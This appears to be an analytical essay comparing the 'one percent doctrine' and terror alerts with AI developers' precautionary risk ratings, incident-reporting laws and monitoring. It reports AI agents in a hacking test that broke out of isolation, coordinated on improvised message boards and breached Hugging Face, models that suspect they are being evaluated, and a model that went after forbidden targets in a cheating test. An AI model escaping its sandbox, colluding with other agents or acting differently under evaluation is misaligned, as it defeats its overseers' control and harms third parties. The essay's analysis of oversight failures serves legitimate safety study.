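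In 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which was supposed to give people practical information about particular threats. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, described the new system as silent since its inception. Perhaps no threat in those four years was specific enough for an alert, or perhaps officials had become reluctant to issue one.

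### When an alert is followed by nothing

Supporters of public alerts argue that when a quiet month follows a warning, the warning may have worked. More guards and watchful passers-by could persuade terrorists to give up or wait, and a delay gives the police longer to find them. Israeli bus drivers have stopped suicide bombers because they noticed something odd. The group that bombed nightclubs in Bali in October 2002 had first considered the American embassy in Jakarta, but found it too well protected. Permanent security rather than an alert deterred the group in that case, and it killed about 200 people elsewhere.

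If no attack follows an alert, the alert may have stopped one, the plotters may have given up for their own reasons, or there may never have been a plot. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that alerts prevent every attack or that they prevent none, and that without an alert there would be a one percent chance of an attack each time. Even if alerts are useless, 99 percent of them will pass without an attack. After one alert without an attack, the official should raise the chance that alerts work from 50 percent to 50.25 percent. After eight in a row, it is still only 52 percent.

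If an attack had been 50 percent likely, a single quiet alert would raise the figure to 67 percent. But that assumes the threat was real, which is usually what people are arguing about. Officials who believed Montgomery's codes could have seen the safe arrival of every transatlantic flight that Christmas as proof that the cancellations had worked. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of treating a quiet month as proof that a warning was baseless.

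Better evidence would have to come from plotters or their arrests. For example, a captured planner might say that he called off an attack because of an alert, or an arrest might begin with a call from someone who had heard the warning. Shapiro and Cohen found no orange alert up to mid-2007 that ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Only the August 2004 alert was followed by arrests that officials publicly connected with it. A group was arrested in London, but there is no evidence that the alert led to the arrests. The computer files behind the alert contained surveillance of American financial buildings from before the September 11 attacks, and NBC reported that investigators had come to think the suspects were targeting Heathrow Airport.

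## Do AI developers follow a one percent rule?

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes treat a new model as dangerous because they can't rule out that it is. This closely resembles Cheney's rule, and it is just as vague about how likely the danger has to be. But the developers can test what their own product can do, and they mostly respond by restricting it, which they can later undo. The wider argument for acting now against a possible AI catastrophe is closer to Cheney's, because no test can show whether the catastrophe is coming.

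### Models that nobody could clear

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. When test results are unclear, a company may make a precautionary classification, applying the safeguards for a dangerous capability because it cannot rule that capability out.

In May 2025, Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" whether they were necessary, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Its policy requires them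 for any model that it hasn't shown to be far enough below the threshold for needing them. The company also wanted to practise using the safeguards before it needed them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the product "High" for biology and chemistry, the level for a model that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI admitted in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Fortune (2025) reported that one staff member thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating and explained it in almost the same words.

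In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to hacking. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High in cybersecurity because it said it could not "rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough for that rating.

OpenAI used the phrase again on 7 August 2026, when it said after a few days of tests that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level, which is above High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a goal. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, according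 to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### A capability or an attack?

In each of these cases, the company was unsure what a model could do, not whether anyone was about to attack. A dangerous capability does harm only if somebody wants to misuse it, gets past the safeguards and manages the rest of the attack. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and, if it could, a one percent chance each year that somebody would carry out an attack with its help. The chance of such an attack is then one in a thousand a year. A developer that makes a precautionary classification is responding to the 10 percent chance that the model has the capability, rather than to the chance of an attack.

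Cheney's one percent also referred to a step before the attack. But al-Qaeda hid what it knew, so the CIA had to rely on informants and prisoners, whereas an AI developer has the model on its own computers and can give it the same task a thousand times.

OpenAI also worried about what Astra might be inclined to do. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI wanted to know whether it might do something similar. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

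Tests of behaviour are harder to rely on than tests of skill, because a model may behave differently when it seems to recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in ordinary use.

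### What counts as enough evidence?

Like Cheney, the developers don't wait for a preponderance of evidence, but they start from test results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* says the company judged the model before GPT-5.3-Codex to be very capable at cybersecurity but still below the High level. OpenAI took precautions only when it couldn't easily reach the same judgement about a stronger model.

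By September, the evidence on Astra was much better than anything Cheney had heard about the campfire. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public only recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it worked out how to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and how to give an ordinary user's account full control of an operating system.

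"Cannot rule out" still describes the strength of the evidence poorly. It could mean a one percent chance or a forty percent chance, and the companies didn't give a figure in any of these announcements. Whether a developer can rule out a capability also depends on the quality of its tests. A developer with weak tests can rule out very little, so it may have to take precautions with a harmless model, while one that hardly looks for a capability may never find a reason to suspect it.

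People can also mistake a precaution for a finding. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity in a post. People blurred Cheney's remark in much the same way when they retold it.

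### Turning the safeguards down

The developers' responses are mostly narrow. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop Claude from guiding somebody through the long process of making a weapon, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. People could still use Opus 4 for almost everything else. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model and predicted in *Cyber Safety* that this would affect a very small portion of traffic.

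This response is much closer in scale to questioning a few retired scientists than to invading Iraq. A response this small can be justified even if the danger is unlikely, which was the main result of the expected-loss calculations for the one percent doctrine.

The response at the Critical level was more burdensome. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI also warned users that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

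Some of that legitimate work prevents attacks. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model that it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. Its researchers had already used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's maker classed as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. They had also used it to develop working attacks on 588 unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. If OpenAI had kept the model out of use entirely, somebody else might have found those flaws first. This is the kind of countervailing risk that Stern and Wiener described, and giving vetted users limited access is a sensible way to reduce it.

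The developers have also relaxed some safeguards after finding that they blocked too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes two forms of the company's most capable models. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5 by about 85 percent, because too many of them were harmless. It continued to block riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology.

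In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is true, and if people were sending similar requests to both models, more than half of the earlier blocks protected nobody. This mistake is tolerable because a blocked biologist usually loses some time or gets an answer from a less capable model, and the developer can correct it with a software update. A government that made the same mistake with wars or detentions could not undo it so easily.

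Some precautions are worth taking early because the harm they prevent would be permanent. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer can't get them back, and the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard therefore includes more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so that copying something as large as a model would take a long time and might set off an alarm.

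### Can later tests correct the rating?

An official who follows the one percent doctrine has no reason to respond differently when the estimated probability of a threat falls from sixty percent to five. But a precautionary classification is at least supposed to be provisional. Anthropic said that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. OpenAI tested Astra further and moved from a suspicion to a finding in less than a month.

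That correction was upward, though, and downward corrections are harder to find. Anthropic did not say when it would decide about Opus 4 or what result would settle the matter. OpenAI's High rating for biology began in July 2025 as a precaution for one product. It had become normal by February 2026, when the company applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex "like other recent models". This may be reasonable, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last, and a company gains little by proving an old one harmless. But a rating can therefore stay in place for a long time without anyone confirming the original suspicion.

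Nobody in Washington lost money when officials kept a doubtful report in the threat matrix, but a developer that gives its own model a high risk rating may have to delay the model, pay for more monitoring and annoy its customers. There is therefore at least as much reason to worry that a developer will rate the risk too low as too high.

### Why Opus 5.5 was CB-1 and not CB-2

Some capable models have been kept below the highest level, which would not happen if developers applied "cannot rule out" to everything. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and treated it as having reached CB-1, the level for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but decided that it had not reached CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model was only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of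 the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limited how far it could stand in for scarce human experts.

Anthropic concluded in November that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Teams of experts had used the model to work on difficult biological problems, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were. The blogger thezvi quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. But he complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have been high enough, and describes its method as collecting a lot of data and then judging by "vibes".

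Outsiders have other reasons for caution. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 and noted how much it depended on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Anthropic had also changed its definition of the threshold for new weapons by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). It is difficult to compare two models if the threshold changed between them, even if a company has good reasons to improve the definition.

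A dispute over another threshold suggests that the developers do not apply precaution consistently. Anthropic also watches for the point at which AI greatly speeds up its own research. It concluded that Opus 5.5 had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace, and said that outside testing by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was consistent with this. METR had ten business days, used five tasks, and stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

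Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and thezvi argues that the company could not have been confident of this. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two models fairly close, and it may not measure quite the same thing as Anthropic's threshold. But the estimate does not rule out a doubling. If Anthropic had applied the standard it used for Opus 4 in 2025, it would probably have treated the threshold as crossed.

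Washington Monthly described the one percent doctrine as allowing officials to act when they liked. A precautionary classification can give an AI company the same freedom if the company decides case by case how much doubt justifies it.

### Acting before there is proof

Some people want companies and governments to take precautions against AI even when no model has come close to a threshold. Their reasoning begins with a problem sometimes called the evidence dilemma. A government that waits for clear evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe may not have time to prevent one, but if it acts early, it may impose costly rules against a danger that does not exist, or the wrong rules for one that does.

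In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed training the company's next model from November to January as a precaution. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve the company's safeguards. He considered six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei also called for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of a model if they found the risk unacceptable. A power to stop a whole industry's work needs a much better justification than a six-week delay, which ends by itself.

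One objection is that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify almost anything, as in the parody about an attack from the moon. With AI, the same reasoning can justify a long pause in development, but it can also justify doing almost anything to avoid one, if a pause might let a less careful developer take the lead and that has even a one in a million chance of ending in extinction.

People who fear an AI catastrophe often reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. Many researchers who have given an estimate put the chance well above one percent. If the chance is five or ten percent, nobody needs Cheney's rule to take it seriously. This is a good answer to the charge of exploiting tiny odds, but it doesn't show whether any particular measure would work, a question people also neglected before the Iraq war.

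The estimates may also be too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because there have been many fires, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count, and there is no accepted theory for calculating the chance of one. That leaves expert judgement, and it is hard to know which experts to trust, because people who are good at predicting elections or new AI products may not be good at predicting extinction. If one expert says 0.1 percent and another says 10 percent, the next year's events are unlikely to prove either wrong.

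How much this matters depends on what the measure costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $50 billion, it is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 percent, so the two experts will disagree about it and neither can prove the other wrong. If it costs $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent, and both experts should support it. Governments can therefore agree on cheaper measures, such as independent testing of new models, without agreeing on the odds.

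Unreliable estimates don't justify doing nothing, but they are a reason to prefer questions that somebody can investigate. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divided the danger of its models acting against human wishes into narrower claims, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It concluded that the overall risk of catastrophe from this source was low, and it listed ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A critic can look for evidence against a claim about hidden capabilities, but not against a bare figure of one or ten percent.

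## Do warnings about AI catastrophe hide the ones that matter?

Critics of AI warnings say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, that people stop believing warnings when nothing happens, and that reporting systems fill up with items nobody can check. The evidence for all three complaints is thin so far. The one about reporting systems has the most support, because the maintainers of at least one widely used free program have struggled with worthless AI-written reports. But when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, staff had looked into earlier alerts and misjudged them.

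The complaints about attention and belief concern public argument, where a reader can freely ignore a warning. In a reporting system, somebody has to deal with each report, even if only to close it, so every extra report takes up time.

### Tomorrow's doomsday and today's risks

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity, "a purely hypothetical risk". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to such dismissals, quotes both phrases. Articles in *The Guardian* and *MIT Technology Review* made similar arguments that year, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites them along with several others.

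*Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi suggests they can. Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI and then measured their concerns. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, the stories made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. If one worry simply pushed out the other, concern about current harms should have fallen.

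But a survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, while a regulator has to divide a fixed number of staff between them. The same review article says that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms.

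The FBI's history suggests that this can happen. After 2001, as the bureau moved agents to counterterrorism, its public corruption cases fell sharply. A survey might have found agents as worried about corruption as ever, but they had less time to investigate it. To show the same effect with AI, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after the warnings became prominent.

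It has also become harder to say which dangers are hypothetical. In 2023, an AI system attacking a company on its own initiative was a thought experiment. By the summer of 2026 it had happened, and the monitoring that might have stopped it would also help against something worse.

### The language model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have treated the episode as a false alarm ever since.

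GPT-2 is a better test of a warning than a terror alert followed by a quiet month, because OpenAI eventually dropped its precaution and let anyone download the full model. Abuse on the feared scale did not follow. The delay may have given people time to prepare, but a simpler explanation is that the model wasn't good enough to do much damage. OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment, so it had claimed less certainty than its critics remember.

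GPT-2 can't show whether people believed later warnings less. For that, somebody would have to question the same audience before and after. It is possible, though, to work out how much trust a sensible listener should lose. Suppose an expert says that a danger has a 5 percent chance of appearing within a year, and a listener thinks it equally likely that this figure is right or that it is ten times too high. If the year passes quietly, the chance that the expert was right falls from 50 percent to

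0.95 / (0.95 + 0.995) ≈ 49 percent

After ten such warnings about separate dangers, none of which occurred, the listener's trust is still about 39 percent. But if the expert had put the chance at 90 percent, one quiet year would cut that trust from 50 percent to about 10. Experts who honestly state low odds can therefore be "wrong" many times without deserving to lose their audience. A developer that says only that it "cannot rule out" a danger leaves listeners to guess whether it means low odds or high ones.

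People who might give a warning seem to expect harsher treatment than this. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. They fear being thought alarmist and held responsible for wasting society's resources. In one study, participants imagined that they knew of a possible storm and could give up a quarter of a month's income to warn others anonymously. They were more willing to pay when the storm was unlikely.

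Caviola and colleagues measured reluctance to warn, not whether audiences stop listening. Their results therefore support the worry that some warnings about unlikely catastrophes may be missing because nobody dared to give them, whereas the critics worry that warnings get lost among too many others.

Fear of blame led the intelligence officers who fed the threat matrix to pass on more reports, but it could lead scientists outside an agency to give too few warnings. The difference probably lies in which mistakes other people can see. An officer who passed on a poor report was one of hundreds doing the same, while a scientist who publicly warns of a disaster under her own name is easy to identify if it doesn't happen.

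### What the law makes companies report

New laws on AI incidents could in principle create a queue like the one in Guardian, the FBI's threat database, but they set a much higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include deaths and injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models deceiving their developers in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

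New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

Most of these duties begin once something has gone wrong, whereas people file threat reports about things that might happen. That difference alone should keep the number of AI reports low. California's first public summary isn't due until 2027, so it is too early to compare that number with Guardian's average of 87 entries a day.

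If anything, the thresholds may be too high. The July 2026 breach did not kill or injure anyone, so in California it would probably count only if it met the test for deception. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Travers's plan for terrorism data had a similar aim.

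### Every report was critical

The best evidence of overload comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with a small team of maintainers. The project used to pay people who found security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, came to believe that people were submitting AI-written reports in the hope of the top prize. "That's why every report is labeled critical," he said, according to LWN, a free-software news site.

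In one week of January 2026 the curl team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but after what Stenberg called "a good while" the team concluded that none was a security vulnerability. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the team had received twenty reports since New Year. The FBI would hardly have noticed twenty reports in a month, but they were a heavy load for a few people who have to study the code behind each claim.

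The bounty made weak reports worth sending. Suppose an AI-written report takes five minutes to produce and has a one in a thousand chance of winning $10,000. It is worth $10 to the sender on average, which is good pay for five minutes. If the team needs an hour to check each report, it works a thousand hours for every prize it awards. When every report is labeled "critical", the team can't use the label to decide what to read first. Officials who treat every threat as certain have the same problem.

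Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them publicly worked a little better. At the end of January the project stopped paying for reports. Stenberg said he wanted to remove the incentive to submit badly researched ones, whether or not AI had written them.

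Stenberg had good reason not to target AI alone. The blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* relays his estimate that more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports had led to corrections in curl. Rejecting everything written with AI would have excluded those reports too. His account is good evidence that weak reports took up the team's time, but it doesn't identify a dangerous flaw that the team overlooked because of them.

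### Two referrals a day

AI companies also send reports to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after she spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence. According to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the Wall Street Journal's story, about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged managers to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but decided not to alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

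A dozen people argued over Van Rootselaar's messages, so the messages were not overlooked among other reports. Those people may have misjudged them, the threshold may have been too high, or the messages may not have revealed a plan. Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI still had not shared the messages with the public or the Canadian government. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. Similarly, the FBI had closed assessments of men who later became attackers.

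OpenAI has since said that it would refer the same account today. Its newer criteria allow for users who don't mention a target, a method or a date, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Global News reports that in a letter of 26 February, the company said it had improved the criteria "several months ago", after it closed the account but before the shooting.

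The shooting did increase the pressure on OpenAI. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation, and Sam Altman apologised for the company's failure to alert the police. In September British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to give a warning, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Nobody is likely to sue OpenAI on that scale for a referral that leads nowhere. Such a referral burdens the police and the user, who may be questioned at home because of a short story. OpenAI says it considers this distress when deciding whether to refer someone. But its position now looks much like that of an official deciding whether to remove a threat from the threat matrix.

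The numbers are small so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is a little over two a day. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, which covers OpenAI's evidence to a British public inquiry, describes them as cases of credible and imminent attack planning. The company's own post gives no breakdown. It also gives no earlier figure, as Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), so the effect of the new criteria is unknown. OpenAI's first regular report on the subject is due in early 2027.

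Mueller and Stewart assumed that each FBI lead took two days of work. At that rate, 200 referrals would take police 400 days, which six or seven full-time officers could cover in a quarter. Ten times as many referrals would need about 65 officers. A large country could provide them, but a small local force that received several referrals at once might struggle. Nothing published so far suggests that referrals from OpenAI have overloaded any police force.

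A lower threshold can produce far more reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house, for January to June 2026. That is roughly 700 a day from one company. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, without having to judge what a user intends to do next. The total doesn't show whether investigators can cope with that many reports.

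### Three signals before the breach

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the most serious test of whether AI developers miss warnings because they have too many. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in a supposedly isolated environment. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Some agents got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

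OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. Its technical report of August 2026 describes what staff saw:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no wider response at the time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
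| 5 July | Heavy agent activity had made an internal service fail, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it | They took the service offline, fixed the known weakness and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

On 8 July agents created another message board by a different method. Three days later the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company had "missed and failed to act on" several of them. "Failed to act on" fits better than "missed," because somebody saw each of these signs. Responders investigated two of them within a day or so, and in June they identified the message board.

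The information then did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen such activity in May, and the on-call staff had traced it in June. The company says this happened because the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Its remedies include clearer rules on who must be told about such behaviour and who can stop a test.

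OpenAI does not mention the number of other alerts in its account of these decisions, but that number may still have mattered. A heavy workload probably helped keep the FBI from linking Hasan's messages before the Fort Hood shooting, and OpenAI's staff also failed to connect one sign with the next. But the Webster Commission had counted the documents, and there is no comparable count of OpenAI's alerts. METR can't settle the matter, because its investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the breach, and it did not check OpenAI's report. The available evidence points to a failure of judgement and communication.

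It is also unclear how much a tougher decision on 27 June would have achieved. Some of the agents that broke out in July came from a model that OpenAI trained while the earlier message board was in use, and they soon found a new way to communicate after the company closed the old one. Stopping a single test might only have delayed them. There would have been a better chance of stopping them if somebody had recognised that agents were working together and kept all hacking tests shut until it was understood how.

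### Thirty minutes to rule out a danger

OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof to those who would dismiss an alert. Automated monitors now examine its models' written reasoning and actions in a growing share of training and tests, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

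This is close to Cheney's rule, but the response costs little and is easy to undo. If pausing a test costs $100,000 and would prevent a break-in that would do $10 million of damage, the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above one percent. On 27 June the chance was surely higher, since responders already knew that agents in a hacking test had found a way to communicate and were using it to move around the network.

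OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company developed its methods with hindsight. It had also received alerts about the agents' behaviour well before the breach, and they were not enough, so the duty to pause is likely to matter more than the extra alert.

Automated monitoring is still necessary, because nobody could have read the agents' output as fast as they produced it. The agents produced 70,000 messages and files in five days, and a person spending half a minute on each would need about 580 hours. Even afterwards, METR had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

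The number of alerts could become a problem here, though it does not seem to have been one in July. If the monitors produce two alerts a week, staff can easily spend half an hour checking each one carefully. At twenty alerts a day, the checks would take ten hours, and tired staff would be strongly tempted to call an alert false before the half hour was up. FBI field offices that kept receiving hoaxes became less responsive in much the same way. OpenAI claimed that the monitors would have caught the breach but did not give a false-alarm rate.
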